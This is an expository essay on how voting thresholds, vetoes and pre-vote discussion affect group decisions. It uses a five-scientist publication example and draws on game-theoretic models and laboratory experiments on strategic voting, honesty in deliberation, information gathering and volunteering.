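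The unilateral rule works the same way in reverse. Four scientists agree never to publish, and the fifth decides alone. A group with a higher threshold needs more evidence. In the example with 12 members, K = 12 and q = 0.9, the best arrangement is for three members to follow their signals while nine always vote yes. The probability of wrongful action is then 0.8%, and that of wrongful inaction is 49%. Given the members' values, this is better than the symmetric equilibrium at K = 12, but the average loss is still ten times as large as at K = 7.

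Members have to agree in advance on who takes which role, and Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest doing this before members get their signals. The agreement doesn't have to be binding, because nobody gains by breaking it. But it could be hard to explain to outsiders. A committee of 12 members with a veto each would appear to offer 12 independent checks, even though nine of them had promised to approve everything.

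### Unequal skill

Austen-Smith and Banks show that informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when K is the best K, assuming that all members are equally good at judging the evidence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that only one direction of this result holds when members differ in skill. If informative voting is an equilibrium under a K-majority rule, K must still be the best K, but even at the best K, less skilled members may have reason to vote against their signals.

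In one of their examples, a group has two members, one who is always right and one who is almost always right. Suppose publication is slightly more likely to be good than bad, and wrongly publishing is as harmful as wrongly withholding. The best K is then 1, so a split vote leads to publication. The less skilled member should still vote no whatever her signal, because her colleague then decides alone and is never wrong.

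Informative voting can also be an equilibrium even when another way of voting would serve the group better. In another example, one of three members is always right, and the other two are right more than half the time. Both states are equally likely, and simple majority is the best K-majority rule. If everyone votes informatively, neither of the less skilled members can improve the result by changing only her own vote. But if one of them always votes yes and the other always votes no, the expert decides and the group is always right.

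In both cases, the less skilled members use their votes to give the expert more weight. A group could do the same openly with a weighted rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if the weights and quota are the best possible, it is an equilibrium for every member to vote her own evidence. But the group would have to know who is more skilled and be willing to treat its members differently.

### Members who are unsure of the odds

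Members may also be unable to give a single prior probability that action is good. They might think it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and judge each vote by its worst expected result over that range. Ryan (2019), in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, studied a veto rule with such members and found that the probability of wrongful action still doesn't approach zero as the group grows, except in the equilibrium where everyone always votes no.

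A member who looks at the worst case, though, can't follow the usual reasoning and consider only the cases where her vote is pivotal. Which prior is worst depends on the overall results in the good and bad states, including results she can't change, and her vote may alter which prior is worst. With a single prior, she could ignore the cases where she isn't pivotal, because they add the same amount to the value of a yes and a no.

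A member who considers a range of priors may strictly prefer to vote at random, as a hedge that makes her expected result the same under every prior in the range. Ryan describes an earlier result by Andrew Ellis that such hedging can undermine simple majority too. If members' signals leave them unsure which outcome is more likely to be right, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes at random. Uncertainty about the odds therefore doesn't fix the veto rule, and it can remove the main advantage of simple majority.

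### Do people adjust their votes to K?

The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson thought it was rejecting too many promising start-ups, so it changed its rule to make one partner's vote enough to invest. The partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the effect the firm wanted. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke (2023) use this story to introduce ten experiments on how people respond to K.

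The first experiment involved 140 MBA students in teams of three to five. Each student read profiles of nine real start-ups, with identifying details changed, and voted on each without talking to the team. Four of the companies had grown steadily and five had failed. A team gained two points for investing in a success and lost one for investing in a failure, so it should have invested whenever the probability of success was above one third. Half the teams invested if at least one member voted yes, and the other half invested if at least two did.

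Students voted for an average of 2.86 start-ups at K = 1 and 3.89 at K = 2. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large. The later experiments mostly used people attending an online seminar on entrepreneurship, many of them managers or business owners. The effect was usually smaller but appeared in several versions of the task:

| Version | Participants | Average yes votes out of nine |
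|---|---|---|
| K = 1, 2 or 3 | 351 | 3.74, 4.22 and 4.65 |
| K = 1 or 2, with the option to abstain | 328 | 3.67 and 4.16 |
| Three no votes block, or one no vote blocks | 232 | 4.66 and 5.26 |

The last row tests a veto directly. People voted yes more often when any member could block the investment, as the theory predicts.

Piezunka and Schilke also tested whether people were drawing conclusions from the pivotal case. They asked 196 participants at K = 1 to imagine that their team had invested only because of their own yes vote, and to write about what the other votes implied about the start-up. These participants then voted for an average of 3.45 start-ups, while 205 people who wrote about an unrelated topic voted for 3.84, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. In another experiment, people's estimates of how likely they were to be pivotal did not explain the effect of K.

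The writing task may also have reminded people that they would be to blame for a bad investment. Lewis and colleagues found that people dislike sole responsibility, and this alone could make them more cautious at K = 1. But an experiment with 99 executive MBA students gives some evidence against this explanation. The students knew more than their teammates about some start-ups and less about others, and K affected their votes only when they knew less. Fear of blame would probably have affected votes in both cases. The difference fits the theory, since colleagues' votes should matter less to someone who knows more than they do.

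People seem to have shifted their votes in the direction the theory predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. At K = 1, being the only supporter in a group of six is stronger evidence against the proposal than being the only supporter in a group of three, so group size should change the effect of K. Piezunka and Schilke found no clear sign that it did.

By a rough calculation, changes in how the students voted still offset about 60% of the direct effect of the higher threshold. The calculation assumes that five students vote independently and are equally likely to support each start-up. With the averages from the first experiment, a team would invest in about 7.7 of the nine start-ups at K = 1 and 6.4 at K = 2. If the students had voted at K = 2 as they did at K = 1, the team would have invested in only 4.6 at K = 2.

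Piezunka and Schilke found no statistically significant difference between the decisions of the actual teams under K = 1 and K = 2 in the two MBA experiments (p = 0.09). With only about 50 teams, this doesn't show that the two effects fully cancelled out. When they applied the two-vote rule to everyone's votes, the teams that had expected that rule invested significantly more often than those that had expected K = 1. A group that predicts the effect of a new K from its members' past votes will therefore tend to overestimate how much its decisions will change.

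## Does discussion before the vote repair the incentives?

The MBA students in the start-up experiment voted without talking to their teams, and so do the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, but real juries and committees talk first. If the five scientists told each other their signals, none of them would have to infer her colleagues' evidence from being pivotal, as members with a veto did when they voted against their own signals. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen acknowledges that the voting rule wouldn't matter if jurors talked until they had no private information left. However, jurors may not have a reason to talk honestly.

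Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) makes the case for the veto by adding possible mistrials and communication among jurors, both features of real trials, to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. With either addition, jurors voting according to their own evidence is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

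### A split jury and a new trial

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote against conviction acquits the defendant. In 49 US states, however, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict (Povilonis 2026). If the jurors disagree, the jury is hung and prosecutors can try the case again. A lone juror can therefore prevent a conviction but can't force an acquittal.

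Suppose the scientists adopt this rule, with signals that are right 70% of the time and an evidence threshold of q = 0.5. The panel publishes if all five vote yes and withholds for good if all five vote no. After any other vote, a new panel of five starts again with fresh signals and no knowledge of the earlier vote. If everyone votes informatively, the panel that finally agrees is right with probability

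0.7^5 / (0.7^5 + 0.3^5) = 0.986

A scientist with an unfavourable signal can now change what happens in two situations:

- Her four colleagues all vote yes. Publishing would be right with probability 0.927, but leaving the decision to new panels would be right with probability 0.986. She votes no, as her signal suggests. Under an ordinary veto, her no would have buried a finding that was probably good.
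- Her four colleagues all vote no. Withholding is then right with probability 0.986, the same as for new panels, so she gains nothing by voting yes.

Informative voting is therefore an equilibrium, and the group errs 1.4% of the time in either direction, compared with 16.3% for one panel under simple majority.

Much of this improvement comes from the extra evidence. About 83% of panels split, so the group needs 5.9 panels on average, or about 29 scientists. If 29 scientists voted once under simple majority, they would be wrong 1.2% of the time.

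The equilibrium also requires a new panel to be almost certain after a split vote. If the finding might instead stay secret permanently, a scientist with an unfavourable signal and four favourable colleagues has more reason to vote yes. In this example, informative voting stops being an equilibrium once the chance of a new panel falls below 98.8%. The threshold is this high because most panels split, so a small chance of stopping after each split adds up.

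Parisi and Singh (2025), in *Juries in flux*, examine the case where prosecutors don't retry after a hung jury. A mistrial then has the same effect as an acquittal, so each juror again has an ordinary veto over conviction. They find that enlarging the jury can then make the system worse overall at convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. Jurors who share their evidence before voting should split less often, so discussion, Coughlan's other change, makes retrials less necessary.

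### A straw vote among members who agree on the standard

Coughlan modelled discussion as a straw vote. Each member secretly casts a vote that doesn't count, everyone sees the totals, and then the real vote takes place.

Suppose all five scientists have a threshold of 0.5 and use the straw vote to report their signals. They all want to publish if at least three signals are favourable, so they all vote the same way after seeing the totals. The result is therefore the same for every K from 1 to 5.

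None of the five scientists has a reason to lie about her signal. A scientist's report changes the result only if exactly two of her four colleagues have favourable signals. In that case, her own signal determines which outcome is better for everyone, including her, so misreporting it would lead the group to a decision she considers wrong.

An honest straw vote greatly helps a group with a veto, lowering wrongful publication from 17.8% to 16.3% and wrongful withholding from 48.8% to 16.3%. The group also doesn't need to find the best K. If all five members had a threshold of 0.9, for example, they would wait for four favourable signals under any rule.

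Members can be honest with each other without identical thresholds, as long as their thresholds call for the same decision on the same evidence. Scientists with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 meet this condition because both want three favourable signals out of five. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 are closer together, but they call for different decisions when exactly three signals are favourable.

When evidence varies in strength, discussion can do better than any vote without it. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, scientists who state their estimates and act on the average make each kind of error 1.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% under simple majority. A yes-or-no straw vote would lose some of this benefit.

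Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If everyone expects the straw vote to be meaningless, nobody has a reason to take it seriously or make it informative, and members face the same incentives in the final vote as they would without it.

### An eager member hides bad news

Now suppose four of the scientists have a threshold of 0.6 and the fifth has a threshold of 0.2. The four cautious members need three favourable signals before they want to publish, but the eager one needs only two. Everyone knows everyone's threshold, and the group uses the veto rule.

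If the eager scientist has an unfavourable signal, her report matters only when exactly two of the others have favourable signals. The cautious members then block publication if she reports honestly, because they count only two favourable signals, but publish if she lies, because they count three. With two favourable signals out of five, publication is good with probability 0.3, which is high enough for her to want to publish. She therefore reports a favourable signal whatever she has seen, and her colleagues learn to ignore her reports.

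The group then bases its decision on four signals instead of five, and the cautious members publish only if at least three of the four are favourable. Wrongful publication falls from 16.3% to 8.4%, but wrongful withholding rises from 16.3% to 34.8%. If we weigh the errors by each member's own threshold, the average loss rises from 0.082 to 0.095 for the cautious scientists and from 0.082 to 0.148 for the eager one. She would gain most if she could commit herself to telling the truth.

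Lowering K doesn't solve this. For any K from 2 to 5, publication needs at least one cautious member's vote, so the eager scientist still has a reason to mislead the cautious members. At K = 1 she can publish alone, and the cautious members have a reason to mislead her instead. If one of them has a favourable signal and only one other signal is favourable, an honest report would lead her to publish on evidence that the cautious members find too weak.

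Coughlan shows that if members' preferences are known and some evidence would lead them to favor different decisions, no voting rule makes everyone honest in the straw vote.

### Exaggeration is free for a member with a veto

Members often don't know each other's thresholds. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows that this ignorance can make members more honest under majority rule, but not under unanimity.

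In their example, a jury has three members. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, and eager jurors want to convict if at least one does. Each juror knows her own type and believes that each of the others is cautious with probability c. Before the vote, all three report their signals.

Under unanimity, an eager juror with an innocent signal can gain by falsely reporting a guilty one. Her report makes a difference only if it wins over a cautious juror, which requires both of the other signals to point to guilt. In that case she wants a conviction, so the lie helps her. Lying carries no risk, because she can veto a conviction by voting to acquit if both other signals turn out to point to innocence.

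Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. It matters in two situations:

- Both of the others are cautious and have guilty signals. The lie brings about a conviction she wants.
- Both of the others are eager and have innocent signals. The lie persuades them to convict on no evidence at all, and she can't stop them.

She is honest if the second situation is at least as likely as the first. If signals are right with probability p, this means that

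((1 − c)/c)² ≥ p(1 − p)/(p³ + (1 − p)³)

A cautious juror with a guilty signal faces the mirror image of this choice, so c can't be too low either. Putting the two conditions together gives the range in which everyone is honest under majority rule:

| Accuracy of signals | Chance that another juror is cautious |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 to 0.74 |

The range widens because more accurate signals are more likely to agree. A juror with an innocent signal then has more reason to expect that the others have innocent signals too, in which case her lie would do damage. But when the evidence is weak, majority rule produces full honesty only if jurors are very unsure which type is more common.

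Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that the problem with unanimity is general. They assume that some evidence would convince everyone to act, that all members agree on whether each piece of evidence favors acting, and that any combination of types and signals is possible. Full honesty is then an equilibrium under unanimity only if every possible type of member would make the same decision on the same evidence. If a group can be fully honest under unanimity, it can be fully honest under every other K, but the converse is false.

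The same argument applies at K = 1, except that scientists exaggerate in the opposite direction. A cautious scientist can understate a favourable signal at no risk, because she can still publish the finding herself if her colleagues' reports convince her.

The theorem covers only full honesty. A group with a veto may still share much of what it knows, and Austen-Smith and Feddersen leave open which rule leads to the best partial sharing. Their result casts doubt on the common belief that people talk most openly when everyone has to agree. It also counts against asking members to declare their leanings before a debate. If everyone knows who is eager and who is cautious, and the two types would decide differently, full honesty is impossible under majority rule too.

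### If the group settles the matter before it votes

Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any form of discussion before the vote, from a single round of announcements to private messages through a mediator. They find that a group of N members can reach the same outcomes in equilibrium under every K from 2 to N − 1. Under the unilateral rule (K = 1) or the veto rule (K = N), the group can reach no additional outcomes, and usually fewer.

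To see why, suppose the five scientists can achieve some pattern of decisions at K = 2. They can achieve the same pattern at K = 4 by reporting their signals, working out what the group would have done at K = 2, and then all voting for that. Nobody gains by voting differently, because the other four votes are enough to decide the outcome either way. Each scientist also has the same reason to report honestly as at K = 2, because her report affects the group's decision in the same way.

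At K = 5, a single scientist can break an agreement to publish, so it holds only if every scientist wants to keep it. The same is true of an agreement to withhold at K = 1.

Gerardi and Yariv give an example with four jurors whose signals are right 75% of the time. Two jurors have a threshold of 0.4 and two have a threshold of 0.6, so they disagree when exactly two signals point to guilt. With K = 2 and no discussion, in one equilibrium three jurors vote according to their signals and the fourth, whose threshold is 0.6, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts if at least two of those three jurors' signals point to guilt.

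Getting the same result at K = 3 would require the fourth juror always to vote to convict. She won't, because when she is pivotal and has an innocent signal, the probability of guilt is only 0.5. With discussion, the first three jurors can report their signals, and all four can vote for the verdict that most of those signals support. If that verdict is guilty and the fourth juror has an innocent signal, the probability of guilt is 9/14, or 0.64, so she is willing to vote to convict.

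The equivalence concerns the outcomes a group could reach, but the group may still reach different outcomes under different rules. In an example from Gerardi and Yariv, nine members of a jury of 12 want to acquit and three want to convict. The jurors have no private information to share, so discussion changes nothing. For every K from 2 to 11, it is an equilibrium for all 12 to vote to convict, since no single vote can change the result. If jurors instead vote for the outcome they prefer, the jury convicts when K is 3 or less and acquits when K is 4 or more.

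Gerardi and Yariv show that the equivalence still holds without such self-defeating votes if two conditions are met. Other people's evidence must be able to change any member's mind, in either direction, and each member's own evidence must sometimes matter. They argue that jury selection in American courts is meant to produce juries that meet these conditions. Austen-Smith and Feddersen object in *Deliberation and Voting Rules* that the proof still relies on everyone voting the same way after the discussion. The dispute is over whether members who still disagree after hearing all the evidence will vote with the group or for the outcome they want.

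### Straw votes and free discussion in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested groups of three and six people. Each group guessed which of two jars it faced, and each member privately saw one ball, which indicated the right jar 70% of the time. One guess represented conviction and needed either a majority or a unanimous vote. Some groups held a straw vote first.

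Without a straw vote, many people voted strategically under unanimity. The equilibrium described earlier predicts that members with an "innocent" signal will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The actual figures were 36% and 48%.

The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but the experiment produced fewer. This is partly because moderate differences in individual behaviour add up when everyone has to agree. In a group of six, if members with innocent signals vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, and the others always vote to convict, the chance of a wrongful conviction falls from 19% to 7%. The chance of a wrongful acquittal rises from 49% to 64%. If the others sometimes vote to acquit, wrongful convictions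 become even less likely and wrongful acquittals even more likely. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group decisions with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they have more to lose.

All members in the straw votes had the same interests, so Coughlan's model predicts complete honesty. Gerardi and Yariv note that people tended to reveal their signals, but less fully than predicted. The straw vote therefore pooled only part of the members' information.

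*Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) tested whether strategic voting depends on telling people the exact accuracy of their signals, which no real jury knows. It compared majority and unanimity without stating any probabilities and again found strategic voting. The veto rule therefore needs discussion to repair it even when voters are not told the odds.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested something closer to real discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine voted under simple majority, a two-thirds rule or unanimity. Members had the same interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. Some groups voted without communicating, while others could first exchange any messages they liked by computer.

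Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different decisions, broadly as the theory predicts. Free discussion made the differences much smaller and improved the groups' decisions under every rule. People mostly sent their messages to the whole group and revealed their signals truthfully. Their messages predicted the group's choice well.

This is more honesty than the models predict when interests conflict. Perhaps people dislike lying to a group, or don't notice that lying would benefit them. Either tendency would help a committee as much as a laboratory group, but a scientist whose career depends on a paper has far more reason to work out a convincing lie than someone playing for a few dollars.

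Reaching unanimity doesn't have to take much longer, either. Alan Blinder and John Morgan gave a statistical puzzle and a simulated monetary policy problem to groups who could talk freely before each vote. They found no significant difference between majority rule and unanimity in how long groups took to decide.

### Whose threshold decides

Even complete honesty leaves K with one job if members apply different standards to the same evidence. Suppose the five scientists have thresholds of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. They share all their signals truthfully, and then each votes for the outcome she prefers. The group publishes when the K-th most eager member is satisfied:

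| K | Threshold that decides | Favourable signals needed | Wrongful publication | Wrongful withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.472 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.832 |

If all five thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7, every row would look like the one for K = 3. The rules' results now differ only because members want different things, not because members second-guess each other's votes. K = 2 and K = 3 give the same results because the second and third scientists would make the same decision on any evidence.

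Discussion also restores the veto's protective effect in this group. The most cautious scientist can see the signals, so she no longer has to infer from her colleagues' votes that the finding is probably safe. She blocks publication unless all five signals are favourable. But the group then withholds 83% of good findings, the same share as if everyone had voted informatively without talking.

These figures assume honest discussion, an assumption that is weakest under the veto rule (K = 5). There, the most cautious scientist insists on five favourable signals, while the other four would publish on four. Any of those four who has the only unfavourable signal can get the finding published by hiding it. At K = 3, the scientist with the middle threshold decides, and she already agrees with one colleague about every possible set of signals. The two most cautious scientists would still like to hide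 favourable signals from her, and the most eager scientist would like to hide an unfavourable one.

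## Which rule gives members most reason to get informed and do their part?

So far the five scientists have received their signals without any effort. In practice, a scientist may have to reread the data or rerun an analysis to get any evidence, and she will do this only if it is worth her time. Her effort changes the result only when her vote is pivotal, so its value to her is roughly her chance of being pivotal times the improvement in the decision when she is.

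Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to each of five scientists and a wrong one 0, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and studying the finding gives a signal that is right 70% of the time. If a scientist's colleagues vote out of habit and her vote decides the outcome, studying raises her chance of a right decision from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2. If each colleague votes yes half the time, her vote decides the outcome with probability 0.375 under simple majority (K = 3) and 0.0625 under the veto rule (K = 5), so studying is worth 0.075 and 0.0125 respectively. If each colleague votes yes 90% of the time, studying is worth only 0.01 under simple majority but 0.13 under the veto rule. A veto therefore gives a member a stronger incentive to study when her colleagues approve almost everything.

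The comparison changes if her colleagues have studied the finding and vote their signals. At K = 3 she is pivotal with probability 0.265, and studying is worth 0.053. At K = 5 she is still pivotal with probability 0.124, but studying is worth nothing, because a pivotal scientist should vote yes regardless of her own signal.

For any K, studying is worthwhile for a scientist only if her signal could change her vote when that vote is pivotal. When her colleagues vote informatively, this is true only at the best K. For a group with q = 0.95, the best rule is the veto, so members have a reason to study under the veto but not under simple majority. But the incentive is weak. If the loss is 0.95 from wrongly publishing and 0.05 from wrongly withholding, studying is worth only 0.0009, because a pivotal scientist already has four favourable signals from her colleagues.

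### Choosing the size and the threshold together

Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studied how to choose a committee's size and threshold when its members are identical and gathering evidence takes effort. Members gather too little because each does all the work for their own evidence but shares the benefit with the whole committee. He found that a rule close to unanimity can be optimal only if each member's evidence is accurate enough, regardless of the members' preferences or how much effort the evidence takes.

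Suppose the veto is the best rule for N members, and all of them study the finding. If two members join and the rule becomes N + 1 votes out of N + 2, favourable signals must still outnumber unfavourable ones by N. The standard of proof is the same, but the decision uses two more signals.

A member used to be pivotal when all N − 1 colleagues voted yes. She is now pivotal when exactly one of her N + 1 colleagues votes no. Any of the N + 1 could be the one who does, and each of these cases is p(1 − p) times as likely as the old pivotal case. The value of studying is therefore multiplied by

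(N + 1) × p(1 − p)

If the larger committee has at least as strong an incentive to gather evidence as the committee with a veto, the veto isn't optimal, because the larger committee also has more evidence. For a veto to be optimal, signals must be right at least 79% of the time with five members and at least 92% of the time with 12. If signals are right only 70% of the time and q = 0.95, seven scientists who need six votes have a 26% stronger incentive to study than five scientists with a veto.

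A similar calculation for large committees shows that the required share of votes shouldn't be much higher than p, the probability that a member's signal is right. If p is 70%, for example, a three-quarters rule is too strict. These calculations assume that the group can recruit more members and doesn't treat their effort as a drawback.

The case for a veto is stronger if the group can also choose members with different preferences. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2018) found that the best committee then uses unanimity and is polarised. One moderately biased member casts the deciding vote, and the others, who are extremely opposed to her, provide information.

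### Free riding in larger juries

In 2003, Kaushik Mukhopadhaya argued that larger juries can be less accurate because each juror has less reason to pay attention. He was responding to American judges who thought six-person juries were worse than twelve-person ones.

Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, re-examined his model. Guilt and innocence are equally likely, and a juror who pays attention gets a signal that is right 75% of the time. Paying attention costs her 0.1, and a right verdict is worth 1 to her. Inattentive jurors abstain, the majority of votes cast decides, and a coin toss breaks ties. If all jurors use the same strategy, the model's equations give these results:

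| Jurors | Chance that each pays attention | Chance that nobody does | Chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.699 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.689 |

Twelve jurors are less accurate than one because they often all leave the work to each other. Mukhopadhaya assumed that jurors get nothing if nobody pays attention, which gives them more reason to pay attention. Under this assumption, accuracy peaks at 78% with three jurors and falls to 74% with twelve.

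The jurors would do better if more of them paid attention. If two jurors are already attentive, a third raises the chance of a right verdict from 75% to 84%. The increase is worth 0.094 to her, slightly less than the 0.1 cost of paying attention, but 1.1 in total to a jury of 12.

As Bag and colleagues point out, larger juries needn't be less accurate if jurors can take different roles. If one juror always pays attention and the rest never do, a jury of any size is right 75% of the time, and nobody gains by changing her behaviour. But jurors may disagree about who should pay attention.

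### A rule that wastes evidence on purpose

Gerardi and Yariv (2008), in *Information acquisition in committees*, considered a wider range of rules, which can set any probability of action for each number of favourable reports. They found that under the efficient rule, which makes the best use of the group's evidence, all members will gather evidence only if the last member's signal improves the decision enough to justify the effort of getting it. Getting every member of a larger group to gather evidence requires a rule that sometimes ignores the evidence. Such a rule is the best choice when gathering evidence takes little enough effort and more members are available than the efficient rule can motivate.

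Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and q = 0.6, so each scientist loses 0.6 if the group wrongly publishes and 0.4 if it wrongly withholds. Studying the finding lowers a scientist's payoff by 0.02. With five scientists and K = 3, if the other four study the finding, the fifth would rather vote no without studying, because her signal would reduce her expected loss by only 0.013, which is less than 0.02. Simple majority can motivate only three scientists to study, and their average loss from wrong decisions is 0.108.

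Now suppose the group always publishes after four or five votes in favour, but only 82% of the time after a three-two vote. An automatic no vote then does more harm, because it can turn a four-one vote into a three-two vote and put a good publication at risk. This gives all five scientists a reason to study the finding, and the average loss falls to 0.086. The loss would be 0.082 if the group always published after a three-two vote and all five still studied the finding.

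This works only if the group can commit to the rule. After a three-two vote, all five scientists would prefer to publish. If they expect to ignore the lottery, it no longer motivates anyone. Gerardi and Yariv note that a large enough group wouldn't need to waste evidence if members could see who had done the work. The group could threaten to decide against the evidence whenever someone hadn't done their part, and it would never have to carry out the threat.

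Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, describe a related remedy for groups whose members initially favour action. The group can require stronger evidence for acting than members will want once they have seen the evidence, which gives them more reason to look for it. Committees that seem too cautious about their favourite proposals may therefore be motivating their members to gather evidence.

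### Buying information in the laboratory

*Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on these incentives with students in Mexico City. Groups of three or seven guessed the colour of a jar. Each member could pay to see one ball, which indicated the right colour two thirds of the time, and then vote or abstain. The price varied randomly up to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. Under unanimity, the group chose one colour unless every vote cast was for the other.

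| Group | Predicted share buying information | Actual share | Predicted correct decisions | Actual correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 56% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Seven, majority | 39% | 33% | 71% | 63% |
| Three, unanimity | 44–46% | 27% | 63–64% | 56% |
| Seven, unanimity | 22–25% | 27% | 63–64% | 56% |

People bought more information under majority rule, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only about as large as the standard errors. Group size had no effect, although the theory predicts a large one. Groups under either rule were right less often than one person would have been after seeing a single ball.

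One reason is that people voted without information. Under majority rule, uninformed members should abstain and let informed members decide, but more than 60% of uninformed members voted. Elbittar and colleagues could explain the results by assuming that about 40% of people trusted their hunches too much to pay for evidence.

Unanimity does better when the group gathers shared evidence step by step and votes on when to stop. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues) models a committee that keeps collecting evidence until enough members vote for one of the two options. Rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, partly because impatient members have less influence over when it ends. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from the laboratory. Majority rule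 produced faster and less accurate decisions, and groups were better off under unanimity even after counting the cost of the evidence.

Unlike under the veto rule, one member here can only prolong the search, because the group needs unanimity to choose either option.

### When a yes vote is costly

Members may also lose something by supporting action, even if they all know that it is good. Suppose the five scientists want to report a safety breach to a regulator, which will act only if K of them sign the report. Each scientist gains b if the regulator acts, and each signer loses c because signing strains her relations with the laboratory's management.

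At K = 1, this is the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. Each scientist would sign if nobody else did, but would rather someone else did it. Let x be the probability that each stays silent in the symmetric equilibrium. Signing gives a scientist b − c for certain. Staying silent gives her b unless all N − 1 colleagues are silent too, so she is indifferent when

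b − c = b(1 − x^(N−1))

This gives x = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody signs is x^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If c is a fifth of b, each of the five scientists signs with probability 0.33, and the chance that at least one does is 0.87.

| Members | Chance that each signs | Chance that someone signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

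As the group grows, the chance that someone signs falls towards 1 − c/b, which is 0.8 here. Each member's expected payoff is b − c in a group of any size, so having more colleagues doesn't help her.

The unilateral rule can lead to too much action, through the unilateralist's curse, when acting takes little sacrifice and members disagree about whether it is good. It can also lead to too little, through the volunteer's dilemma, when members agree that acting is good but whoever acts must make a sacrifice.

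In the laboratory, though, larger groups do better than this theory predicts. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all.

If K is between 1 and N, the scientists face a threshold contribution game, which Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed in 1984. It has several equilibria. In one, exactly K scientists sign, and none of them can withdraw without making the report fail. In another, nobody signs, because a single signature would be wasted.

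There can also be equilibria in which everyone signs with the same probability r. A scientist is then indifferent when her chance of being pivotal equals c/b. For K = 3 and c/b = 0.2, this means

6r²(1 − r)² = 0.2

The solutions are r = 0.76 and r = 0.24. The report gets enough signatures 91% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, so the outcome depends heavily on what the scientists expect of each other.

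Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered refunds, under which members pay only if enough of them contribute. A scientist whose signature stays secret until K have signed doesn't risk wasting it, but she may still hope that K others will sign without her.

At K = 5, no scientist can leave the work to others, because the report needs all five signatures. This is a yes-or-no version of the weakest-link game, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. He imagined an island where each resident builds a dike along her own stretch of coast, and the lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected.

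At K = 5, everyone signing is an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing, so each scientist has to trust the others to sign. With c/b = 0.2, she should sign only if she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that all four colleagues will. If their choices are independent, each must be at least 67% likely to sign, or at least 92% likely in a group of 20. With refunds, signing at K = 5 is never worse for a scientist than refusing.

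John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested weakest-link games in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16 people, the minimum effort soon fell to the lowest possible level, while pairs who kept the same partner usually reached the highest. A veto removes the incentive to free ride, but members of a large group may not trust each other enough to contribute.

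### Trying something new together

Members sometimes have to try an option to learn whether it suits them. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) studies groups that vote repeatedly on whether to keep trying such an option. A safe option gives everyone a known payoff, while a risky one is good for some members and worthless for others. Members can discover that the risky option is good for them only while the group is using it.

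Suppose the five scientists try working on separate projects instead of a joint one. Separate projects are worth 2 a year to those they suit and nothing to the others, while the joint project is worth 1 a year to everyone. Learning is so fast that the delay barely reduces their payoffs. Two have found that separate projects suit them, and each of the other three still has probability p of being suited.

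Under simple majority, a third winner would give the winners permanent control. Each undecided scientist has a one-in-three chance of being that winner, which would gain her 1 a year. Otherwise she is stuck with separate projects, which are worth only 2p to her on average, so she loses 1 − 2p. She wants to continue only if

1/3 > (2/3)(1 − 2p)

This means p must be above 0.25. If it is lower, the three undecided scientists vote to stop. Everyone can foresee that this vote would soon force early winners back to the joint project, so the group never starts. A scientist deciding alone would always try something she could learn about so quickly, since she could go back if it didn't suit her.

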